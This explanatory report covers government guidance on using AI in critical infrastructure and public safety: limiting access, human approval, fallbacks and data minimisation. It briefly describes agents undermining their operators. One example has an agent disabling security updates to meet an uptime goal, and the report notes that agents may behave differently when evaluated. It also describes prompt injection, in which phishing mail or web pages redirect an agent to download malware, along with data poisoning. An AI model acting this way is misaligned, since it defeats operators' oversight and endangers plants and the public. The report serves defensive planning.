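# Using AI in critical infrastructure and public safety: limiting its access, keeping people in decisions and planning for its failure

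## What operators are told to do, and why

Critical infrastructure consists of services, such as power, water, transport, hospitals and communications, whose failure would endanger public safety, health or the economy. Their operators have long relied on automatic control, and many now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict when a generator will fail, draft maintenance reports or monitor networks for intruders. Public-safety organisations (police forces, fire and ambulance services, emergency call centres and emergency-management offices) are adopting similar tools.

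Governments mainly advise both groups to limit the data and systems that the AI can access, keep people responsible for decisions with serious consequences, and stay able to do the work when the AI fails or has to be removed.

A hypothetical example shows the purpose of each instruction. A water utility uses an AI tool to estimate how much chlorine remains at the far end of its pipes. The utility then switches to a different reservoir, but the tool was trained on data from the old one, so it keeps reporting a normal level while the real level falls. If the tool can only read measurements and display an estimate, the only result so far is a wrong number on a screen, but if it also controls the dosing pumps, people are drinking under-treated water. An operator who has to approve each dosing change might notice that the estimate doesn't match a tap sample. If the crew still knows how to test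 the water and set the pumps by hand, treatment continues while engineers take the tool out of service.

### Predictive models, language models and agents

The dosing pumps belong to the utility's operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Engineers often describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which divides them into levels. Sensors and actuators sit at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and the ordinary business network at levels 4 and 5. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies use these levels to show where AI usually runs. Their advice depends on the kind of AI, which tends to differ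 by level.

Most AI at levels 0 to 3, close to the machinery, consists of predictive models. These learn from past measurements to estimate a quantity or classify a case, for example to predict that a bearing will fail within a month or to flag a pressure reading as abnormal. Plants have long used statistical forecasting and simple machine learning, and some modern controllers run small models on the device itself to detect anomalies or hold the equipment in a known safe state. Because the output is narrow and an engineer can compare it with what happened afterwards, the agencies mostly ask for ordinary engineering discipline. They want operators to test a model on separate equipment first, then check it continuously, and return to working without it if its performance falls below a set threshold.

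A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text, answers requests in ordinary language and can state falsehoods fluently. Operators usually use LLMs on the business network, at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the plant. Developers normally build some randomness into an LLM, so it can give different answers to the same question. That is tolerable in a draft report but makes LLMs a poor fit for safety systems, which have to respond the same way every time. CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

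Someone gives an AI agent a goal, such as keeping a server's downtime low, and access to software tools and data. The agent then plans the steps and carries them out without a person starting each one. Most current agents have an LLM at the centre, and some can create further agents to handle parts of a job. Agents built on an LLM have all its weaknesses, and those weaknesses can affect the actions they take. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies give the strictest advice for such systems in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). They tell operators to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

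The six agencies open the same document by observing that agents already operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". If that is right, some organisations had already exceeded the limit it recommends before it was published.

### Who wrote the advice, and how much force it has

The OT principles appeared on 3 December 2025. Three of the nine authors are American (CISA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the National Security Agency's AI centre), and the others are the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under the principles, owners and operators of critical infrastructure should understand AI's particular risks, decide whether a given use in OT is worthwhile, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The oil company BP, five firms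 that sell network or security products and a number of Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the text.

The guidance on agents followed on 1 May 2026. ASD's ACSC wrote it with CISA, the National Security Agency and the Canadian, New Zealand and British centres. It is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for developers, vendors and operators of agents. That audience includes police forces and public ambulance services as parts of government, though the guidance does not discuss policing or emergency dispatch. For OT, it refers readers to the December principles.

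Both documents are advice, not law. The nine agencies state that their principles are voluntary and override no existing legal duty. The Australian publication carries a notice that its contents are general and not legal advice. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, as saying on the release of the agent guidance that his agency "encourages" developers, vendors and operators to review it. Sector bodies do much of the circulation. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, sent its members the guidance with a note stressing least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as needed. Obligations that a regulator can enforce come from other sources, particularly sector rules and AI legislation.

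The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more detailed guidance. It already publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations of every kind, and on 7 April 2026 *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a "profile" of the framework, a version for critical infrastructure. The profile is planned to help operators state what they need from an AI system in terms that developers and suppliers can act on, including predictable behaviour, gradual rather than sudden loss of function, and safe states on failure. It is needed because, as CISA and its partners had pointed out four months earlier, existing international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that plants require.

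One item in NIST's plan shows how unsettled the field is. Among the systems that infrastructure operators might use, Sheh and Stanley list agents that respond to cyber incidents autonomously, provided that their guardrails have passed testing. About three weeks later, the six agencies advised using agents only for low-risk tasks, which would rule out responding to an intrusion at a power company. The two positions can be reconciled, because NIST describes what operators may come to trust after enough testing, while the six agencies describe how to behave until standards and test methods mature. Still, an operator who reads only NIST's plan will have a different idea of what is acceptable now from one who reads only the agencies' advice.

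American documents from the autumn of 2026 onwards also use a different term for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, executive agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. Older documents keep their wording.

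The executive order renames AI "super intelligence" (SI) but keeps the existing federal definition, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans have set. CISA and its partners used the same definition in December 2025. A federal notice about "SI" in a pumping station may therefore concern a modest model that predicts bearing wear. The order also starts work on a new statutory definition, so the scope could change later, while state laws and international standards still refer to AI.

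### How AI systems fail

The agencies base the three instructions on a list of ways AI can go wrong. They illustrate the list with invented scenarios and give no figures for how often each failure occurs. The list is a judgement by security specialists and engineers about what can happen, and operators still have to work out which of these failures matter at their site.

The first risk is false output, which stems from how LLMs are trained. Developers generally train them to give answers that resemble material people have rated highly, and mostly do not train them to recognise questions beyond their knowledge. When a model is given such a question, it makes up a plausible answer, which specialists call a hallucination. Supplying the right manuals or records helps, but ASD's ACSC and its co-authors warn that the model may still draw on its internal knowledge without indicating where it has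 done so. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's hallucination becomes the next one's input. In a control room, an operator may act on false information about the plant, which can lead to unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment or a halt in production.

Predictive models miss faults and raise false alarms. CISA and its partners urge operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose, for example, that a model examines 10,000 pump readings, of which 10 come from a failing pump. It catches 9 of those 10 and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the healthy readings. That produces about 100 false alarms and 9 true ones, so an operator who answers every alarm finds a real fault roughly one time in twelve. False alarms cause needless shutdowns and distract operators from everything else on the screen.

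Model drift is a loss of accuracy over time as real conditions come to differ from the data the model was trained on. A new pump, a different raw material or a changed process can cause it, as happened at the invented water utility, even if no one has touched the AI software. The software may not alert anyone to the change. Some models are weak from the start because plants spread over many sites struggle to collect clean sensor data. The rare conditions just short of an accident are especially hard to capture, so a model may have the least data on the situations where people most need it to be right.

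Outsiders can also cause errors on purpose. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its operator. The attack works because the model receives the material and the operator's instructions in the same stream of text. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors give the example of an agent that monitors incoming email and follows instructions in a phishing message to download malicious software, which spares the attacker from having to break in. A web page that the agent reads during a search can also contain hidden instructions. Attackers can also corrupt the data a model learns from, or craft an input, such as an altered image, that the model will misclassify.

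AI systems gather sensitive data in one place because they are more useful when they have more data. At a plant, this data can include network diagrams, equipment inventories, schematics and the logic of the control sequences, which stay useful to an attacker for years because plants change slowly. Anyone who steals it learns where tampering would do the most physical damage. If the plant uses AI agents, the collection also includes the passwords and keys for every tool they use. A trained model can also retain, in statistical form, routine voltage or flow readings that the plant might otherwise discard.

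Engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular output, which slows recovery from failures and weakens audits. Agents make this harder because two identical requests can lead to different actions, a task may pass through several agents, and the logs can be so long and repetitive that the useful lines are hard to find. Researchers are developing tools that explain a model's decisions, but CISA and its partners call it an open question whether those tools are good enough for OT. When different agents handle planning, retrieval and execution, it may also be impossible to tell afterwards which agent, or whose design choice, was responsible for a wrong payment or record entry.

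An agent can also do harm with correct information, by meeting its goal in a way nobody wanted. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require restarts.

The remaining causes involve the people who work with the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its lack of warning, without enough checking. Staff who treat the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well will miss whatever the AI misses. Over time, staff also lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. That loss undermines the fallback, the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over when an AI system is unavailable or no longer trusted. Skills fade fastest when the system is reliable, because staff then have few occasions to practise without it.

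These causes make one another worse. Drift goes on for longer when nobody can see inside the model, and longer still when nobody routinely checks its output. This is why the agencies rely on more than one precaution. Restricting the AI's access limits what a false reading can trigger, but does not make the readings more accurate. Putting a human in the loop, so that a proposed action takes effect only after a person approves it, helps only if that person can still judge the proposal. A fallback is of little use if the operator does not realise it is needed.

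### When an error moves equipment or sends armed officers

If an LLM misquotes a figure in a draft budget, someone can correct it. A mistake in OT can do more harm because the output can open a valve, trip a breaker or make a pump deliver a dose. The nine agencies mention systems that deliver chemical or biological agents, run a dam or a wastewater plant, or direct road traffic. In each of them, a wrong command can injure people, and restoring the software from a backup does not reverse physical effects such as the release of water from a dam.

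CISA and its partners warn that when AI acts directly on the controls, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Tighter links between automated actions also let a fault spread from one part of a plant to the next before anyone has understood the first alarm. When an AI system only recommends maintenance, people have days to object.

In public safety, AI output directs people rather than equipment. Suppose software watching a school's cameras labels an umbrella as a rifle, and a dispatcher passes the alert on. Officers arrive armed, in a hurry and expecting a gun. They may have seconds to decide whether to use force, and the person holding the umbrella bears the risk. The opposite error can be just as serious. Software that ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint delays an ambulance, and the caller has no way of knowing why. In both cases a check is most useful before dispatch,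 when a second look at the picture or another question to the caller can still change what happens. This is consistent with advice from ASD's ACSC and its partners that organisations classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

### Attackers with agents of their own

Operators have to make these decisions while attackers are adopting AI too. On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. These frameworks are software packages in which LLM-driven agents carry out stages of a cyber attack, such as finding weak points and exploiting them. The alert lists ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA uses the term "super intelligence (SI) agents", in keeping with the September order. By the time of the alert, the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such packages at federal civilian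 agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations.

CISA gave no count of the attacks, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies they had affected, as Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. The alert is good evidence that these attacks reach infrastructure operators, but weak evidence of how often they do or how much damage they cause.

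According to CISA, attackers use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but they work faster, against more organisations and along more routes at once. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* includes passages from a warning the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued on 13 November. In them, the bureau states that attackers had used the ARTEX package since at least August against sectors including energy and health care, and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. It adds that the package lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations.

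Small utilities can no longer rely on skilled attackers ignoring them. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled human attackers used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, so everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. AI agents are cheap enough to run that attackers can give an obscure organisation the same close attention. Faster detection does not solve the problem by itself because, as Roth observes, an alert may arrive in seconds but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

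Some of this activity targets physical equipment. Several US agencies have warned that attackers are studying American installations of Siemens S7 controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. The attackers use AI-generated scripts "disguised as legitimate monitoring tools", according to the agencies' advisory, quoted in PC Gamer's *'This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat'*. The quoted passage describes reconnaissance and preparation but no damage.

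Keeping people in charge is harder when attacks move quickly. John Harmon of Elastic, a company that sells security software, told MeriTalk that defenders cannot counter machine-speed intrusions with human-speed processes alone, and called for AI to sort and respond to threats while people oversee the critical decisions. Elastic has a commercial interest in that answer, but Roth describes the same difficulty. CISA advises operators to name in advance the people who may contain an attack, and to let them use measures that the organisation has already approved and tested. This allows a faster response without giving AI more authority, because people still make the decision but settle the hardest part of it before the attack begins.

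Most of the alert's other advice is familiar: exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates promptly, strengthening log-ins, giving users and programs only the access they need, and dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. Operators should protect their own AI too. According to ExecutiveGov, National Security Agency guidance warns that adding AI to OT creates new openings for attack while adversaries use AI to find openings faster. An agent with standing access to a plant's controls is one of those openings, because anyone who takes it over can do everything the agent can.

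## Deciding which tasks to give to AI

Operators determine much of the risk before they install anything, when they choose what to use AI for and how much it may do by itself. CISA and its partners want them to compare AI with other ways of meeting the need and to judge every option against the same requirements. Operators then decide how much authority to give the AI, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

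### Whether the job needs AI

A useful problem statement describes what is wrong with the service without specifying a remedy. If a power company writes that it loses too many hours of output to generator failures, its engineers can compare a predictive model with a vibration sensor that has a fixed alarm limit, more frequent inspections or a new generator. Writing that the company needs an AI maintenance platform would choose a remedy before that comparison is made.

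CISA and its partners advise operators to consider whether an established capability would do the job before pursuing a newer, more complex one. For repetitive tasks, ASD's ACSC and its partners also suggest considering whether the organisation could cut back or drop the process. For example, a utility can stop producing a weekly report that nobody reads, which is safer than having an agent write it.

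The comparison has to include the cost of running the AI. A model in a plant may need extra computing hardware, more security equipment and staff to maintain it. Many commercial services also charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*, five national cyber agencies warn that these charges are hard to forecast and that AI agents use more tokens because they reprocess earlier material at each step. The agencies suggest smaller or locally run models for simpler tasks.

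Some operators acquire AI without deciding to, because vendors now build it into certain operational technology (OT) devices. A plant that replaces an old controller can get AI with the new one, and the AI may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features and let operators switch them off.

If AI still looks like the best option, the operator should write down what it must achieve, with numbers where possible: how many faults it has to catch, how many false alarms staff can tolerate, how fast it must respond, and how poor its results may get before staff go back to the old method. Speed matters most when the AI helps control the system, because a correct command can do harm if it arrives late. The operator should also record the conditions in which the model has proved accurate. Sheh and Stanley's plan for NIST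 includes monitoring systems that watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity". At the water utility with the chlorine estimator, such a record would have listed the old reservoir, and the switch to a new one would have prompted a fresh test.

### The generator case

CISA and its partners illustrate the business case with a fictional organisation that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator. The failures are causing high downtime and maintenance costs, and the organisation wants 30 days' warning so that it can order parts and plan the repair. It needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and a system that can process large amounts of plant data almost immediately.

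It also sets safety and security requirements. Staff must protect the collected data and log all access to it. Data collection may use at most 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth. False alarms must be rare and come with enough context for an operator to act on them. The project succeeds if it cuts downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and raises overall equipment effectiveness by 10 per cent. Overall equipment effectiveness combines running time, speed and quality of output.

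These targets are easy to check, but the case lists only one risk, that the organisation might replace equipment too early. It includes neither the cost of a failure that the model misses nor a limit on how many it may miss. It requires "reliable" detection and "rare" false alarms but does not put a number on either. It also lacks the comparison with a non-AI alternative that the same chapter recommends.

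Missed failures can cost more than a maintenance cut saves, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the organisation spends $4 million a year on maintenance and saves 15 per cent of that, or $600,000, by trusting the model and reducing routine inspections. Each year, two failures that inspectors would have caught go unnoticed, and each costs $500,000 in lost output and penalties. The organisation has met its maintenance target but is $400,000 a year worse off. It may also have met its downtime target, if it saved more hours on planned shutdowns than it lost to the two breakdowns.

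The loss in this example comes from the inspections that the organisation dropped. If it had kept them all and added the model, a missed warning would have left it no worse off than before, but it would also have saved less. A business case should therefore state which existing checks will continue and for how long, and what the equipment is for. A hospital, for example, may discover a missed fault in its backup generator only during a power cut, when the harm is no longer mainly financial.

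### Four levels of authority

Neither the OT principles nor the agent guidance contains a scale of authority. Both, however, treat AI that supplies information differently from AI that acts, and actions that a person has approved differently from those that nobody has. Together these distinctions give four levels, shown here for the generator:

1. The AI informs. It displays an estimate of the generator's condition, and staff decide what to make of it.
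2. The AI recommends. It proposes replacing a bearing within the month, and engineers put the proposal through their normal procedure for changes.
3. The AI acts after approval. It prepares a command to reduce the generator's load and sends the command once an operator agrees.
4. The AI acts alone within fixed limits. It adjusts the load inside a range that engineers have set, and a separate safeguard keeps it within that range.

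People have less chance to stop an error at each higher level, and at the fourth level only the limits contain it. An operator should choose the lowest level that solves the problem. The fictional organisation wants a month's notice of failures, so it needs a recommendation and has no reason to give the model access to the controls.

People need to check AI's output even when it is only used to inform them. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* describes an August 2026 draft guide to using generative AI to compare an organisation's security policies with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The AI marks each area as aligned, partially aligned, misaligned or not addressed, and NIST wants qualified staff to review the result before anyone uses it in a decision.

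### Where the AI sits in the network

The operator also has to decide where in the plant's networks the AI will run. CISA and its partners give example uses for each level of the Purdue model:

| Purdue level | What is there | Example uses of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or reveal unusual readings |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
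| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and the historian, a database of past measurements | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | LLMs and agents for business processes, and joint analysis of plant and office data |

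The generator model belongs at level 3, where it can analyse the historian's data. Its authority depends on its permissions rather than its level. With read-only access it can only advise, but with permission to send commands it could stop the generator. An LLM on the business network can also affect the plant if it omits an urgent repair from the work orders it drafts.

The agencies' warning that LLMs "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions applies wherever the LLM runs. It is less clear whether the warning applies when an LLM only contributes to a person's decision. For example, an engineer may read an LLM's summary of the night's alarms before restarting a machine, and the summary may omit an alarm that would have changed the engineer's decision. The cautious course is to treat the summary as part of a safety decision and have the engineer read the original alarms.

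The advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks also requires the operator to judge which tasks qualify. Moving a training course to another day is low-risk, but moving a safety valve inspection is not, even though both are calendar entries in the scheduling software. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors want designers to build in controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself.

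Public-safety users may own more OT than they realise. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a bulletin announcing a draft revision of the guide, counts building automation and physical access control as OT, which would include a police station's electronic locks. The Purdue model is of little use for call-handling software, but the levels of authority still apply. Software that transcribes an emergency call informs the dispatcher, software that proposes a priority recommends, and software that sends the ambulance itself acts.

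### Testing in stages

CISA and its partners advise testing AI in stages. Early trials on test equipment can be crude, because the aim is to find obvious faults quickly and try again. Simulated controllers speed up this work when the physical effects don't matter. The next trials should use more realistic systems that are still separate from production, including "hardware in the loop", in which real control equipment runs against a simulated process. The AI should enter the live plant only after enough of this testing, and then for further tests. A vendor's own results can help if the operator checks whether the vendor used the same operating system versions and communication protocols as the plant.

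A careful first step in the live plant is to run the generator model on real readings without using its output to make decisions. Engineers keep to the existing maintenance schedule and compare the model's warnings with what they find. They log its inputs and outputs with timestamps, and a simple statistical check alerts them when its predictions move outside their usual range. If the model performs well, it can begin to make recommendations.

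Testing parts separately can miss faults that appear only when everything runs together. In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, Matthew Rogers, an industrial control specialist at CISA, says of short, isolated tests that "until you test it for real on your whole system, you just don't know". Rogers was discussing plans to cut off and recover systems during an attack, but the same applies to AI. A model that predicts well on a test bench may still flood the control room with alarms during a plant start-up.

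Serious failures are rare, which makes it hard to gather enough evidence that a model can detect them reliably. A model that misses one generator failure in four still has about a 6 per cent chance of catching ten out of ten. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misses fewer than one failure in a hundred, engineers need to see it catch about 300 in a row. No single power station will see that many, so operators have to draw on historical data, simulated faults and records from similar machines elsewhere, and check how closely each source matches their own plant.

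If engineers replace a part as soon as they get the model's 30-day warning, they never find out whether the part would have failed. They can recover some of that information by examining the old part for wear.

Before raising the AI's authority, an operator should have results from the full range of conditions, including start-ups and different seasons, that count misses as well as false alarms. The operator should also know how often staff rejected the AI's proposals and why, and have seen the crew run the process without the AI. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors call a stepwise increase "graduated autonomy" and advise operators to evaluate an agent continuously to decide when to expand its scope and when to reduce it after failures.

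### The cost of waiting

All this takes time, and the service may suffer in the meantime. If the fictional generator is out of action for 400 hours a year and the AI would cut that by a quarter, the operator loses 100 hours of output for each year of delay. Neither group of agencies estimates such losses. An operator who counts only the harm that AI might do will tend to reject it even where the existing method is worse.

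Staff shortages strengthen the objection. A utility that cannot fill an engineering post may have nobody looking at its vibration data, so it should compare a predictive model with having no one check the data rather than with an attentive engineer. The shortage also makes the model riskier, because fewer people are available to notice its mistakes or take over from it.

Security firms make a similar argument about cyber defence. John Harmon of the security vendor Elastic cites his company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. He also says two-thirds of security operations centres lose a full day each week to combining data from disconnected tools, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. AI that only informs staff can collect and sort this data, which would recover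 much of the lost day. But stopping an intruder within eight minutes may require a system that acts before anyone has reviewed the case.

Speed is also dangerous when the defending system is wrong. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that AI agents' failures, as well as automated attacks, may unfold faster than people can respond (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). An agent that mistakes a maintenance engineer's laptop for an intruder could cut off a control room in seconds. Isolating an office computer is easy to reverse, so an operator has a better case for automating that than for letting an agent disconnect plant controllers.

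Governments also encourage adoption. One aim of NIST (2026) is to enable the United States to lead in applying AI to cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, and Sheh and Stanley's planned profile is meant to give operators "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools". The token guidance gives cyber defence and incident response top priority when AI capacity runs short. All five agencies that issued it also signed the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. An operator can follow both by using AI heavily to analyse threats while limiting how often it acts on them, but this loses some of the speed Harmon wants.

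### Whether authority can grow with evidence

Defenders of caution can reply that it is temporary, since an operator can give the AI little authority at first and more as the evidence improves. This works fairly well for the generator model. Its output is narrow, engineers can check its warnings by inspecting the generator, and the plant gets some benefit from those warnings long before anyone considers letting the model act.

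The reply is much weaker for agents. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors write that the results of current evaluations can change with small changes in meaning and from one scenario to another, and that the evaluations capture only part of real use. They conclude that these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. Yet ASD's ACSC and its co-authors also tell operators to rely on evaluation when they extend an agent's autonomy. The two pieces of advice are consistent only if the extension stays within low-risk work, where a misleading test result does little damage. A good record of scheduling meetings would then be a reason to let the agent schedule more meetings, but not to let it change a pump's settings.

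An AI's record at one level of authority is also weak evidence of how it would perform at the next. When an operator must approve each action, the operator blocks some of the bad ones, so the completed actions make the AI look safer than it would be alone. Counting the rejected proposals corrects part of this error, but it does not show how the AI would cope with the consequences of actions it took without approval, which would change the readings it receives next. A software update can also make earlier results unreliable.

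The agencies give no date or test for deciding when standards and evaluation methods are mature enough to relax their advice on agents. Sheh and Stanley's profile is at an early stage, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, to which the OT principles refer operators, is being revised, so an operator who waits for the standards to settle could wait for years. What operators lose by waiting is a good reason to use well-tested models now to inform and recommend, but a weak reason to let agents act on equipment, because the benefit is uncertain and nobody can yet measure the risk well.

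### Checking the decision

Someone outside the project, such as an internal auditor or a safety engineer from another site, can check whether the organisation made the decision properly. The reviewer first checks that the problem statement and the comparison with other tools were written before the purchase, because a team that writes them afterwards tends to justify what it has already bought. The requirements should include a maximum number of missed events and the point at which staff stop using the AI, and a named manager should have accepted the remaining risk.

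The reviewer then compares the approved authority with what the system can do. If the organisation approved the tool only to make recommendations, an engineer can try using the tool's account to send a harmless command to test equipment with the same permissions as the live system. If the command goes through, the tool has more authority than the organisation approved.

Test results should come from the version now in use and cover the plant's current operating conditions. The reviewer can also pick one occasion when performance fell below the agreed limit and ask the shift staff what they did. If they kept using the AI, the limit had no effect, and managers should reduce the AI's authority until they find out why.

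## Limiting the data an AI system receives and passes on

An AI tool that can only make recommendations can still give away a plant's secrets. The operator has to send it data, and anyone who breaks into the computer that holds that data can steal it. CISA and its partners advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models that an outside party hosts. Few useful tools can work without any sensitive data, so the operator has to find out how little each one needs. The agencies' advice amounts to six steps:

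1. List the data the task needs, with a reason for each item.
2. Remove everything else, including details that come attached to the data the task does need.
3. Choose where the model will run.
4. Control the route by which data leaves the plant's network, and any route back.
5. Settle in the contract what the vendor may do with the data.
6. Log what leaves, and who or what sent it.

The first two steps save work later, because data that never leaves the plant needs no contract clause or outside storage.

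### What an attacker can use, and for how long

Engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams and control logic, stays useful to an attacker the longest. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, by the Australian agency ASD's ACSC and its partners, gives the example of knowing that address 1250 on a control network is a circuit breaker. Such facts are unlikely to change in five years and may hold for 20 or more. An attacker who learns them has time to write malicious software for that plant and test it before using it.

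If someone steals a control system's layout, the operator might have to rebuild much of the system to change it, whereas a stolen password takes minutes to replace. Safety logic is especially sensitive because it shows which readings trigger a shutdown, and so which ones an attacker would have to falsify to prevent one.

Measurements such as pressure, flow and voltage go out of date quickly, but they can reveal when a factory is running or a household is at home. A model trained on them can keep those patterns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies warn of model inversion, in which an attacker studies a model's outputs to reconstruct details of its training data. An operator who wants to remove this information may therefore have to retire the model as well as delete the original readings.

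Much of this data is already outside the control network. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest checking whether vendors, consultants and insurers hold copies, and whether there are copies in emails, on laptops or in backups. Antivirus software can also send copies of plant files to an outside company. An operator should make these checks before connecting an LLM to the office document store, since the LLM may be able to search everything in it.

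### Removing what the task does not need

The operator can decide what data a tool should receive by starting from the output it has to produce. A tool that predicts bearing failures needs vibration readings and repair dates, but not the names of the technicians who did the repairs. Software that transcribes an emergency call needs the audio, but not the history of earlier calls from that address. Police forces must also follow rules on criminal records.

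If a field is useful but sensitive, masking replaces the real values with realistic false ones that keep the same overall distribution. Codes can replace the names of sites and machines. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends software that removes passwords and other secrets from what staff type into an LLM before the LLM receives it.

NSA and its partners advise giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so a summary that an LLM writes from restricted diagrams would also be restricted. Without that rule, an engineer could email the summary to someone who isn't allowed to see the diagrams.

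### Getting data out without letting anyone in

The easiest arrangement to build is a standing connection, in which the AI service logs in to the plant's historian database whenever it needs data. Anyone who takes over the service can use the same login. If the plant has not divided its network well, the intruder may reach the controllers from the historian.

With push-based transfer, a computer inside the plant selects the data and sends it out on a schedule, and the AI service cannot request more. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, issued in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, extends this to all connections, recommending that each start from inside the plant. The plant's firewall can then refuse all incoming connections, and an attacker who scans it from outside finds nothing to log in to.

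Push-based transfer still carries a small risk, because most network connections carry replies. A hijacked AI service could send a malicious reply that exploits a flaw in the plant's software. One-way hardware removes this risk by putting only a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* calls such hardware a powerful way to enforce the push-only rule, though the company sells it. But the receiver cannot send a request for a lost file, so the sender has to number the files and repeat some of them.

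An audited staging area is a separate computer between the two networks, where the operator leaves files for the AI service to collect. Software on it compares each file with the list of approved fields and records what passes through. This guards against the operator's mistakes as well as attackers. If an engineer exports a whole database by accident, the check stops the file before it leaves. If the operator deletes files after collection, an intruder on the staging computer could read only those still waiting there.

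A vendor sometimes needs access to the plant's systems, for instance to repair a model that runs there. NCSC and its partners recommend giving this access through a brokered connection, where a guarded intermediary relays and records the vendor's session. The operator switches the link on for the repair and off afterwards.

They also want a written business case for every connection, stating whether the plant needs it, what an attacker could do with it, whether it would make the plant harder to isolate in an emergency, and which senior person accepts the risk. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology* that US agencies give similar priority to dividing a plant into zones and defining the permitted paths between them. Waterfall Security objects that the NCSC guidance is fairly abstract and needs expertise that the smallest sites generally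 lack. Waterfall has a commercial interest in making this objection, but it is plausible. A small utility could start by blocking all incoming connections and scheduling one daily export.

### From a pump sensor to a work order

Suppose a water utility wants a cloud service to warn it when bearings are wearing out in its 40 pumps. A sensor on each pump measures vibration 10,000 times a second, or 36 million times an hour. The utility could arrange the data flow like this:

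| Stage | What moves on | What the utility removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor to plant computer | Raw vibration, bearing temperature and pump speed | Nothing yet, since the data is still inside the plant |
| Plant computer to staging area | An hourly summary: vibration strength in eight frequency bands, temperature and speed | Raw samples, controller addresses, alarm limits and control settings |
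| Staging area to AI service | The same summary under a code, such as K7 | The pump's name, site and place in the process, and any unapproved field |
| AI service to maintenance office | "K7: inspect bearing within 30 days" | Links, attachments and any text outside the agreed format |
| Maintenance office to repair crew | A work order for the pump, after an engineer has checked the warning | The code, which a planner looks up in a list that never left the utility |

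An attacker who took over the AI service could read the stored summaries, copy the model and work out when each coded pump runs. The customer account probably includes the utility's name, and running patterns may show which pumps matter most, so the codes would slow down someone who knew the plant but might not stop them.

The attacker could also change the recommendations. A false warning would waste a crew's time, but an engineer with a handheld vibration meter would probably find that it was false. A suppressed warning is more dangerous because nobody would have a reason to check the pump. The utility therefore needs to keep some routine inspections that do not depend on the service.

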